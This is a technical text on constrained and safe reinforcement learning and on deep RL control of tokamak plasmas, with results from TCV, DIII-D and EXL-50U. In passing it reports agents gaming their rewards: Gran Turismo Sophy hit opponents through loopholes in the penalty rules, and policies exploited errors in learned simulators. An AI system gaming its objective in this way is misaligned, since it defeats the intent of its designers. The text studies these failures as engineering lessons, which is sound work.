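Racing etiquette can't be measured, unlike the shape physicists want. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy to play a realistic PlayStation driving game. It raced against people who expected fair play, though it never drove a real car. Human stewards decided who was to blame for a collision, while the game signalled to the agent only that two cars had touched.

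The main reward was the distance covered along the track since the last observation, with penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or sliding. When only progress was rewarded, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a crash. The researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on an opponent and a matching penalty for losing ground, so the agent couldn't earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car.

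Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that penalizing every collision made a racing-game agent brake too cautiously and give way in early tests against skilled drivers from the game's developer. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand, but the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty under every version. Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, the agents were pushing cars out of the way in a test race, and the feedback was that stewards would disqualify them.

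In the week that remained, the team combined a small penalty for any collision with a larger one for hitting a car from behind. On the Sarthe circuit, where speeds were highest, it added a third penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the selective ones punished clear offences without making the agent drive too cautiously. The agents lost the July team event 86–70 and received two collision infractions and a warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. In October the agents won 104–52, although stewards penalised them twice for excessive contact in the last race.

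Changes to the reward accounted for only part of the improvement between the two events. Wurman and colleagues also enlarged the network, improved the training and chose better practice opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and stopped being competitive. An engineer therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from the reward formula alone.

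The team didn't rely on the reward to choose the final policy either. It filtered thousands of saved policies by lap times and collisions, ran the best through set tests, and let a committee and test drivers decide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends that any project log the real measures of success separately from the training reward.

### Limits as constraints

A penalty sets a price for breaking a limit, and the designer has to guess what price will produce acceptable behaviour. The constrained MDP from the previous section lets the designer state the acceptable amount instead. With a single constraint, each step has a cost, such as 1 whenever a joint turns too fast, and the expected discounted total $C(\pi)$ must not exceed a limit $d$. The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which keeps a price but lets training find it. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected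 return, the policy maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

and after each round the algorithm adjusts the price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

With a cost limit of $d = 25$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, a measured cost of 40 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.15, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

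This update is the integral term of a PID controller, with the cost as the measurement and $d$ as the set point. Integral control is slow to respond, so the Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit and can keep rising after the policy has started to improve. One variant adds proportional and derivative terms to make the multiplier respond sooner.

Other algorithms avoid the multiplier. Constrained policy optimisation, as *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) summarises it, solves a small optimisation problem at each update to find a better policy within the cost limit. Another method improves the reward while the cost is acceptable and reduces the cost when it isn't.

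### What an average allows

A limit on expected cost doesn't restrict how the cost is spread over runs. If a designer allows an average cost of 1 per run, a machine that incurs a cost of 1 every time satisfies the limit, and so does one that runs perfectly 999 times and then incurs a cost of 1,000. If 1 is a scratch and 1,000 is a destroyed machine, the owner would not regard the two machines as equally safe. Discounting also reduces the weight given to late damage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

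*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the optimal policy itself has this fault. At each step, an agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then stops. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step is also optimal. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but the random one does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes, and 20 or more in about 2.6%.

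A chance constraint limits how often a run may go wrong. In the form given by *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the machine must stay in a set of safe states $\bar{C}$ for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\bigl(s_t \in \bar{C} \text{ for every } t \le T\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A strict enough expected-cost limit can guarantee that a policy meets a chance constraint. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs aren't discounted, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of any violation can't exceed that number, so keeping it below 0.001 keeps the probability below one in 1,000. However, the limit also rejects some policies that meet the chance constraint. For example, a policy that fails in one run out of 1,000 but spends 50 steps outside the safe set in that run has an expected cost of 0.05,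 which is above the limit.

Chance constraints also suit budgets. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. If the car's average consumption equals the battery's capacity, the battery will run out on many trips, so the useful limit is on the probability of running out. However, a chance constraint doesn't measure severity, so crossing the boundary by a millimetre counts as one failed run, the same as crossing it by a metre.

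Stricter versions allow no failure. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the almost-sure constraint, under which the total cost must stay within its limit with probability 1. Designers can also require every step to meet the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates per-step limits with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare, where the aim is often to stay safe during learning as well.

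### Ending the episode and restricting the commands

Engineers often enforce limits in training without a constrained MDP. One way is to end the episode when the policy violates a limit, so that it loses all the reward it could still have earned. For example, the EAST simulation stops if the current is more than 50 kA off target or if the diverted plasma touches the wall. This penalizes the policy only if the future reward would have been positive. In the tank example, where the reward was minus the distance from 60 °C, a policy could gain by ending the episode early, because it would stop accumulating negative reward.

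A termination rule can hide unwanted solutions that the reward would otherwise allow. Training runs for simulated walking robots usually stop when the torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for gaits with different amounts of foot contact in which researchers removed this rule. The simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

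Hard action limits make some commands impossible. In EAST, the supply voltage limits how far each coil current can change in one step, and no current can exceed the rated 12.5 kA. The reward adds a softer limit by lowering the score for coil currents starting at 95% of the rating. In the three detailed episodes, the largest current was between 10.4 and 11.1 kA. Removing the misused coils from the TCV policy's actions was also a hard limit, and more dependable than penalizing their use. Hard limits hold however badly training goes, but they restrict only the commands, so the plasma can still drift into the wall while every coil stays within its rating.

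| Method | When an engineer would choose it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Some violation is acceptable, as with energy use or wear | The price is too low or makes the policy timid |
| Early termination | Anything after the violation is worthless, or simulating it wastes time | The policy ends episodes on purpose if its rewards are negative |
| Limit on expected cost | Damage adds up over many runs and the owner can state a budget | Rare runs do severe damage |
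| Chance constraint | Any violation counts as a failure and the owner can state a tolerable rate | Severity doesn't count |
| Per-step or almost-sure constraint | A single violation is unacceptable | Training may find no useful policy, or may miss the limit anyway |
| Hard action limit | The limit applies to a command, such as a coil current | Permitted commands lead to a dangerous state |

These methods combine easily. The EAST design uses penalties, termination and action limits together, though no limit on expected cost.

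### How often trained policies break their limits

Writing a constraint into the training problem doesn't ensure that the trained policy meets it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe RL methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included crossing an arena with hazards and walking under a low ceiling. Each policy trained for 500 million steps, and the limit on cost, the measure of constraint violations, was 25 per episode. For comparison, the paper also tested PPO, a standard RL algorithm, with no constraint.

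| Method | How it handles cost | Settings within the limit | Settings with the best reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned price | 23 of 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 of 24 | 6 |
| PID-Lagrangian | Learned price with PID terms | 19 of 24 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 of 24 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 14 of 24 | 3 |
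| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 of 24 | 1 |
| PPO Sauté | Shows the policy its remaining budget | 6 of 24 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 of 24 | 2 |

The fixed penalty kept the agent within the limit in only half the settings. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but usually earned little reward, though tuning may explain some of that. Changing one general PPO training setting raised its reward on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. PPO Sauté came from research on almost-sure safety, but it usually failed to meet even the weaker limit on the average.

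These figures also come from a lenient test. Tomilin and colleagues averaged the cost over 128 test episodes, so a policy could pass even if some episodes had costs well over 25. They did not test chance constraints or other stricter limits.

During training, violations are much more common. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured how often policies exceeded the cost limit while learning. On CarButton, a simulated driving task, the rate was 90% with the ordinary Lagrangian method and 85% with the PID version. The paper's new method reduced it to 50% by adapting active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a classical technique that estimates and cancels disturbances. On another task, CarCircle, the rates for the three methods were 47%, 53% and 21%, respectively. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but such rates would rule out training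 on most physical plants.

The results are even worse when the limit is hard. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian method had to keep simulated systems from crossing a safety boundary. Its final policies had a hard-violation rate of 43% on a pendulum and 59% on a quadrotor. The pendulum figure varied by 49 percentage points between training runs, which suggests that some runs violated the limit almost constantly and others hardly at all. Choosing the best saved policy helped, but the quadrotor's rate was still 35%. A version that overrode unsafe commands while the system ran had no hard violations, by construction.

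## Training in a simulator and moving to the machine: magnetic control of fusion plasma

Researchers who control plasma with deep RL train the policy in a simulator and install only the finished version, which keeps trial and error off the machine. Success depends on how closely the simulator matches the machine and how well the policy tolerates the differences.

### From simulator to machine

Degrave and colleagues developed a procedure for TCV, and later groups have kept most of it. It starts with a simulator. Theirs, called FGE, solves the Grad–Shafranov equation together with circuit equations for the currents in the coils and the metal vessel. The Grad–Shafranov equation describes a ring of plasma whose pressure balances the magnetic force on it. FGE represents the plasma's interior by a few adjustable numbers, including its pressure, its electrical resistance and how strongly its current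 concentrates at the centre. It doesn't calculate how heat spreads through the plasma.

A fuller model would run more slowly, and FGE is already slow. A typical training step takes about 2 seconds on one processor core, according to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). Simulating one second of plasma takes 10,000 steps, or about five hours of computing.

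The simulation also has to model everything between the network and the plasma. TCV's electronics filter and delay the sensor signals, so the researchers added a delay and random noise, with sizes taken from recordings of a steady plasma. They gave the simulated power supplies a fixed delay, a fixed offset and a further offset that changed randomly between episodes. With the real supplies, a coil's current could stick at zero while changing direction if the policy requested too little voltage. The researchers used the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage while a current changed sign. They used the same method, which they call learned-region avoidance, to keep policies out of plasma states that FGE models poorly.

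The training program used domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, it drew new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile from ranges based on past experiments, and held them constant until the episode ended. The policy never received these values, because no sensor measures them directly.

Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator at once and usually took one to three days. Each episode began with a plasma reconstructed from an earlier experiment, at the moment the policy would take over. Afterwards the team froze the weights, removed the calculations used only for exploration, and compiled the network and its table of targets into a single program. An automated benchmark checked that the program always met its 50-microsecond deadline. The team then loaded the program into TCV's control system and did not adjust the weights further, a practice called zero-shot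 transfer.

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator and the machine, and the loss of performance this causes. Researchers can measure the loss by running the same policy on the same task in both. The differences come from physics that the simulator leaves out, wrong values for quantities such as resistance, and sensors and actuators that behave differently from their models. Training can make the loss worse by reinforcing any behaviour that works in the simulator, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong.

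Simulators can also mislead engineers about classical controllers. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, checked their simulator by running the machine's own PID controller in it. EXL-50U is a compact tokamak that the company ENN operates in China. In one of two test discharges (single runs of the machine), the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped control, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds. The match improved once the researchers multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added noise in which each error resembled the last. They attribute the factor of 2.3 to a mismatch in the measurements, but an error in the simulated strength of the coils would look much the same.

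Domain randomisation is the main defence against such errors. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's uncertain settings and $P$ for the distribution from which the training program draws them, training looks for the policy with the best average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\right]\right]$$

Suppose the designer randomises the heat loss in the first section's water tank between 0.5% and 2% a minute. Holding 60 °C then takes between 10% and 40% power, and a network that receives only the temperature can't tell how much is needed. Training therefore favours a policy that changes the power steeply around 60 °C. If the power changes by 50 percentage points per degree, the resting temperature varies by only 0.6 °C across the range of heat losses. But a steep response amplifies sensor noise and can oscillate when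 commands arrive late. A wider range of heat losses would need an even steeper response to keep the temperature as steady.

### TCV

Degrave and colleagues thought it reasonable to aim for a plasma current within 5 kA of its target and an outline within 2 cm. They checked the outline after each experiment with an equilibrium reconstruction, which is accurate to about 1 cm. The table gives root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large errors. The snowflake is a plasma with two X-points, places where the magnetic field lines around it cross. Its exhaust therefore reaches the wall at several spots instead of one or two.

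| Plasma | Error in outline | Error in current |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence: stretch, move, divert, shut down | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| ITER-like shape with neutral beam heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| Reversed D shape (triangularity of −0.8) | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| Snowflake | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

The researchers also held two separate plasmas, called droplets, in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. They concede that existing methods could probably do the same, but only after a great deal of design work.

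Tracey and colleagues then tried to make the policies more accurate. One change was a stricter reward, in which a component's score fell to 0.1 at an error of 2.5 cm instead of 5 cm. They compared each policy's error in simulation with its error in one experiment on TCV.

| Task | Policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a simple outline | Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
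| Hold a simple outline | Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Hold a simple outline | Stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Place the snowflake's X-points | Earlier policy | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| Place the snowflake's X-points | Stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

On the simple outline, the stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the policy that was more accurate in simulation tolerated this less well. The error grew during the experiment, which fits their explanation. But the difference could also be due to chance, since it was less than 2 mm and there was only one experiment per policy.

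The snowflake result is more worrying because, although the stricter reward roughly halved the error on the machine, the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the period before control failed, so a policy can score well on accuracy while it is close to losing control of the plasma.

To reduce the constant errors seen in 2022, Tracey and colleagues also gave the policy the average error in plasma current since the start:

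$$\bar{e}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

In simulation, this greatly reduced the constant error without requiring a recurrent network, which might overfit to the simulator. It doesn't fully replace the integral term of a PID controller, because when an error persists, the average stops growing once it equals that error.

Starting some simulations partway through the experiment also cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10. Previously, a policy spent days learning to divert the plasma because it had to get through the early part of every episode before it could try.

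### DIII-D

Subbotin and colleagues trained policies for DIII-D in a simulator called NSFsim, which also models how heat moves through the plasma. Training a policy took less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads. The researchers ran two sessions on the machine, using policies trained under different assumptions about heating.

For the first session, each training episode began with a plasma at a random temperature, which then cooled because the simulation included no neutral beams to heat it. On the machine, one policy kept the plasma's centre on target for 3 seconds, three times the length of its longest training episode. But the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma expanded because the beams heated it more strongly than in the reference experiment, which raised its pressure, and because the policy's total coil current was 15% lower.

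For the second session, the researchers took measured profiles of temperature and density, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4 and held them constant throughout each episode. The resulting policies performed about equally well at every pressure tested. Over 11 experiments with the same target, one of the policies kept the mean distance between the plasma's outline and the target below 1.2 cm in most cases. This figure covers only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, so it excludes transients. The error was also uneven, with the X-point typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which their training didn't control.

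The researchers credit the improvement between sessions to the treatment of heating. That is plausible, since the new policies no longer drifted as the beams changed. However, the new policies also trained from more varied starting points. They used 2,230 plasma states from 14 discharges, while the policy that let the plasma expand used 119 states from 5 discharges.

Each policy also depends on how the coils are wired. DIII-D's operators can reconnect the coils through a patch panel, usually to produce a different plasma shape, and this changes which coils are active and which way their currents flow. The researchers restricted each policy to one configuration, so rewiring requires a new one. A PID controller would need changes too, but an engineer could make some of them by hand.

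### EXL-50U

Two overlapping teams published experiments on EXL-50U in August 2026. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler simulator than the other groups did. The simulator's equations are linear and treat the plasma as a rigid ring that can move. The policy receives the errors in plasma current, horizontal position and height, and sets six voltages. It has about 1,400 weights and trained in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. A PID loop still handled the fast coils that stabilise the plasma vertically, because the policy was too slow for them.

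In one discharge, the policy controlled the plasma for 650 milliseconds. The horizontal offset averaged 0.5 cm, compared with 1.6 cm in a similar discharge under PID. The policy controlled the plasma current no better on average and less steadily, with a maximum error of 32 kA compared with 19 kA under PID. The size of the horizontal improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of mean squared errors, and those in the text imply a typical error larger than the maximum listed in the table.

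The reward covered only current and position, and the policy left the coils that shape the plasma almost unused. It also relied heavily on one pair of coils, which Guo and colleagues warn could reduce vertical stability in more demanding plasmas. Policies trained on limited plasmas, which touch the wall, couldn't fully sustain diverted ones. The rigid-ring model cannot represent the change of shape.

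Xing and colleagues used deep RL for the fast vertical loop itself. Better vertical control would be valuable on this machine, where 38% of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those. Their policy receives the plasma's height $Z_t$ and sets a single voltage. Its reward is the reduction in the height error since the last step:

$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

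Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the first error minus the last, so a large swing in between would not change the total. Discounting makes such a swing lower the total, because the penalty for moving away comes before the reward for coming back.

In simulation, the researchers compared the policy with PID and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical method that calculates the best linear feedback for a given model. They trained the policy and designed the LQR on one discharge, then tested all the controllers on another, where the target height rose by 5 cm and then came back down. The tracking score in the table adds up the error over time and gives later errors more weight.

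| Controller | Tracking score (lower is better) | Typical coil voltage |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.1 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with an integral term | 9.2 | 36.8 V |
| Deep RL | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| Deep RL with an integral term | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

Without an integral term, the policy scored about half as well as PID. Adding the term made the policy the most accurate of the five, though it then used more voltage. The same change improved LQR even more. Much of the error therefore came from the mismatch between the two discharges, and the integral term, a standard remedy in classical control, removed most of it.

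The policy controlled more than ten real discharges. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 milliseconds under the policy. The mean error was typically 1 to 5 mm under both, and the policy used less voltage every time. But the policy always took over a plasma that PID had just been holding steady to within a few millimetres, so the comparison doesn't test whether deep RL would remove the oscillations of about 5 cm that PID commonly leaves in diverted plasmas on this machine. In one discharge, tracking got visibly worse when the plasma current began to ramp down. The researchers measured the benefit of the integral term only in simulation.

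Researchers have also studied magnetic control with deep RL for other tokamaks. Adishchev and colleagues cite papers on HL-3 in China (2024) and EAST (2026), and *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites one on WEST in France (2024). Some of the HL-3 research replaces the physics simulator with a model learned from past shots.

### What deep RL adds

On EXL-50U, the policy's clearest gain over PID was that it used less voltage for similar accuracy, which leaves the power supply more room to respond to a disturbance. But the researchers compared the policy with existing PID settings, which nobody had tuned to save voltage. A retuned PID controller might narrow the difference.

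Guo and colleagues compare their 30 to 40 minutes of training with the days or weeks that engineers typically spend tuning PID on the machine. The training time excludes building the simulator, fitting the power supplies and writing the reward, which Tracey and colleagues call "an art". Much of that work is done only once for each machine, though, and a new plasma shape then needs little more than another training run. Deep RL is therefore more useful for a research tokamak such as TCV, which often changes the plasma's shape, than for a power plant that repeats one scenario for years.

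A neural network can offer similar flexibility without trial and error. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, start from the same optimisation problem as deep RL and simplify it. They assume that fast classical controllers keep the coil currents at their requested values and that currents in the vessel wall are negligible. The controller then doesn't have to plan ahead. At each moment it only needs the shaping currents $I_s$ that would bring the plasma closest to its target shape:

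$$\min_{I_s}\; d\bigl(S(F(I_s,\theta)),\; s^{\text{targ}}\bigr)$$

Here $F$ calculates the plasma's magnetic field from the coil currents and the plasma's internal properties $\theta$, $S$ extracts the shape, and $d$ measures its distance from the target $s^{\text{targ}}$. Existing codes can solve this problem, but not fast enough for real-time control. Wang and colleagues trained a network to imitate one of these codes, using up to 2.2 million solved examples. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to generate the examples.

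On TCV, this controller held a diverted plasma to within about 7 mm while the beams changed its pressure. Degrave and colleagues reported 5.3 mm for the diverted part of their basic sequence, but the plasma had a different shape, so the comparison shows only that the two methods' errors are in the same range. In simulation, one network handled many shapes, which Wang and colleagues say no published RL controller for a tokamak had done. The network outputs only target coil currents, which classical controllers convert into voltages, so engineers can add protection between the network and the hardware.

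The method doesn't directly correct errors in the plasma's shape, and a conventional feedback controller did better on one asymmetric plasma. Early experiments became unstable until the team removed the vessel wall from part of the model, and they never found out exactly why. In another experiment, the controller began a planned early shutdown. TCV's protection system classified the falling current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. Any new controller could have triggered this.

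*Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (Ross, Holt and colleagues, 2026) keeps even more of the classical design, including the tables that relate coil currents to plasma shape. MAST-U's engineers normally calculate these tables before each experiment, and the tables become less accurate as the plasma moves away from the state they describe. Ross and colleagues trained networks on simulated plasmas so that the control system could recalculate the tables as the plasma changed, while keeping them readable to engineers. A companion paper with the same main title (2026) describes an experimental demonstration on MAST-U.

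These alternatives weaken the case for deep RL in shape control, where physicists have good equations and can compute correct answers for a controller to learn from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep RL is more general, because designers can add physics to the simulator without changing the algorithm. It can also learn to handle fast instabilities and hardware problems such as TCV's sticking power supplies, which are left to other controllers in the simplified problem. A fair test would give both methods the same target shapes and disturbances on TCV, where both have already run.

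Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building the SPARC tokamak in Massachusetts, partly funded the work of Wang and colleagues and employs one of them. This indicates that the company is interested in this kind of controller, but not that SPARC will use one.

### What researchers still don't understand

It isn't clear which simulator errors matter. On EXL-50U, a simulator that modelled the plasma as a rigid ring was enough to train a policy that held a limited plasma in place, while at DIII-D a far more detailed simulator produced a policy that let the plasma expand towards the wall. The DIII-D policies also issued a command every millisecond in training and every quarter of a millisecond on the machine, without obvious harm. The direct way to find out which errors matter would be to change one part of the simulator at a time and run the resulting policies on the machine, but this would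 take a lot of experimental time, and none of these groups did it.

Nobody has a reliable rule for how wide the randomisation should be. Too narrow a range leaves out conditions the policy will meet on the real machine, as may have happened with the plasma's resistance at TCV, and too wide a range makes the policy less accurate, as in the tank. The researchers at TCV and DIII-D based their ranges on past experiments. A new tokamak has none, so its designers would have to take the ranges from theory or from other machines.

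Some policies also work outside the range they trained on. One DIII-D policy had trained on a reference experiment with only short 2-megawatt pulses of beam heating, yet it controlled a plasma under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts. Its errors were larger than usual and disappeared after the beams switched off. Feedback partly explains this, because a command that pushes in the right direction helps even when its size is wrong. But that doesn't tell us how far outside that range a policy will keep working. When Tracey and colleagues moved the target position in simulation without retraining, a shift of 2 cm barely changed the reward, while 10 cm reduced it from 98.5 to 84.7 and 20 cm reduced it to 33.5.

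Subbotin and colleagues propose that a power plant treat the randomised range as the limit of normal operation and trigger machine protection when the plasma leaves it. This is a sensible precaution, but operators would need to know when that had happened. The researchers note that some of the quantities that define the range, such as the temperature inside the plasma, are rarely available in real time.

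The largest uncertainty is whether results from these machines carry over to ones where a disruption would do far more damage. Degrave and colleagues expect their method to work on other tokamaks because the same magnetic equations apply, but they can't predict how well. They also warn that their policies aren't guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a machine that can't tolerate disruptions needs a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, a device that shuts equipment down when a reading passes a limit. Sensors are a further problem, because the TCV policies relied on 72 magnetic signals, and Wang and colleagues expect few of the magnetic sensors inside the vessel to survive the neutrons in a power plant.

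Researchers in the experiments so far also learned from mistakes that might be unacceptable on an expensive machine. At DIII-D, the second set of policies followed a session in which the plasma had drifted towards the wall, and at TCV a disruption showed that a more accurate policy could still lose control. At ITER, engineers would want to find such faults in simulation before the first discharge, when nobody could yet have checked the simulator against the machine.

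## Training from recorded data when no good simulator exists

Engineers can train a shape controller in simulation because physicists know the magnetic equations well. No equally reliable simulator exists for many other properties of a plasma, such as its rotation. A tokamak plasma spins around the ring at speeds that vary from core to edge, and this pattern of speeds is called its rotation profile. The profile affects how stable the plasma is and how well it holds its heat. But the DIII-D tokamak has records of many thousands of past experiments, and offline RL learns a policy from such records alone, without trying any actions on the machine.

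### What the records leave out

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) traces the main difficulty to the need to predict what would happen if the plant were controlled differently. A new policy can improve on the old controller only by acting differently, but the records show only what followed from the old controller's actions. The new policy also takes the plant into states that the old controller rarely visited, where predictions learned from the records may be wrong. The difference between the recorded states and actions and those the new policy produces is called distributional shift.

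Mistakes can also compound. Suppose researchers tell a network the best action for every recorded state, and the network still chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in states like those. Over $H$ steps, the worst-case number of mistakes grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the network keeps making more. If researchers could also label the best action in the states that the network itself reaches, the number would grow only as $H\varepsilon$. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 40 mistakes and $H\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

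A common approach is to train a second network to predict the plant's next state, then use it as a simulator. The policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls model exploitation. Suppose the water tank's old controller always ran the heater at between 15% and 25% power when the water was near 60 °C, and the new reward penalises electricity use. The records don't show what happens at 60 °C with the heater off. If the learned model wrongly predicts that the water stays warm, training will favour switching the heater off, and the real tank will cool.

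*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a model with a low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order, so making the model more accurate on average doesn't rule out exploitation. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) describes a possible case on a real tokamak. A learned model tracked a run of 1,314 steps, and control inside a learned model stayed within tolerance. On the machine, however, the plasma drifted after the learned controller replaced PID at 1.6 seconds. This single result doesn't prove exploitation, since a sensor or actuator problem could cause the same drift.

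### Penalties and ensembles

One remedy makes uncertain actions less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the learned model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a typical estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble of models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

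Suppose that running the tank's heater at 20% power has a predicted reward of −0.2, from the cost of electricity, and that the models' predictions differ by 0.01 °C. With the heater off, the predicted reward is 0, but the predictions differ by 0.5 °C. If $\lambda = 1$, the penalised rewards are −0.21 and −0.5, so the policy keeps heating. If $\lambda = 0.1$, they are −0.201 and −0.05, so the policy switches the heater off. A very large $\lambda$ would keep the policy close to what the old controller did.

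Yu and colleagues prove that if $u$ is never less than the model's error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return in the model can't exceed the true return on the plant. In practice they estimate $u$ with a heuristic, so the guarantee can fail if the heuristic underestimates the error. A related method, MOReL, ends the simulated run once uncertainty crosses a threshold. A penalty is more lenient because it lets the policy pass briefly through uncertain states.

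The other remedy is to train the policy across the ensemble, using a different model for each simulated run. The policy then has to perform well under all of them, as in domain randomisation. This helps if the real plant's behaviour falls within the range the models cover. But models trained on the same records can share an error, and their agreement is then misleading.

Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, used an ensemble without a penalty for the DIII-D tokamak because they didn't have the experimental time to tune a penalty on the real machine. They also believed their models, trained on 15,534 shots (runs of the machine), were often accurate for a whole shot, whereas Yu and colleagues had used theirs for only 1 or 5 steps at a time. But the models were overconfident in their predictions.

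On the machine, the policy followed rising targets for the plasma's pressure by adjusting the neutral beams. It slightly overshot the last target and the pressure oscillated, possibly because of a bug that made the beams change power by more than the policy requested. A disruption then ended the test. The policy did much worse at controlling the difference in the plasma's rotation between two depths.

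### Controlling the rotation profile

Sonker, Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, tried to control the whole rotation profile. They used data from about 18,000 DIII-D shots, each with about four seconds of data at 20-millisecond intervals. To simplify the problem, they compressed each profile into two or four numbers, which kept more than 99% of the variation. They trained 25 models on different random samples of the shots.

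The policy sets four quantities: neutral beam power, neutral beam torque, gas and microwave heating. It can control power and torque separately because some beams can point against the others. Gas slows the rotation from the edge inwards because the new particles are moving slowly. Microwave heating tends to reduce the density, which speeds up the rotation. The reward is minus the squared error at 33 depths. Some profiles are unattainable in a given experiment, so the researchers took each training target from another shot in the same session.

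They trained the policy with PPO, drawing one of the 25 models for each simulated shot and using no explicit penalty. They then compared it with 12 other methods in simulations of three past shots that resembled the planned experiment. PPO had the lowest root-mean-square error, at 29.5. EDAC, which learns directly from the records using many critics, scored 32.1, and a network that imitated past control scored 36.5. CQL, which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 80.8.

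Sonker and colleagues conclude that conservative penalties made the other methods too cautious. This fits the results for CQL and for MOPO, which scored 84.6. But MOBILE, which also penalises uncertainty, scored 33.0, so the kind of penalty or its tuning must also matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses PPO with a penalty to train policies for real robots, where a test costs far less than a tokamak shot.

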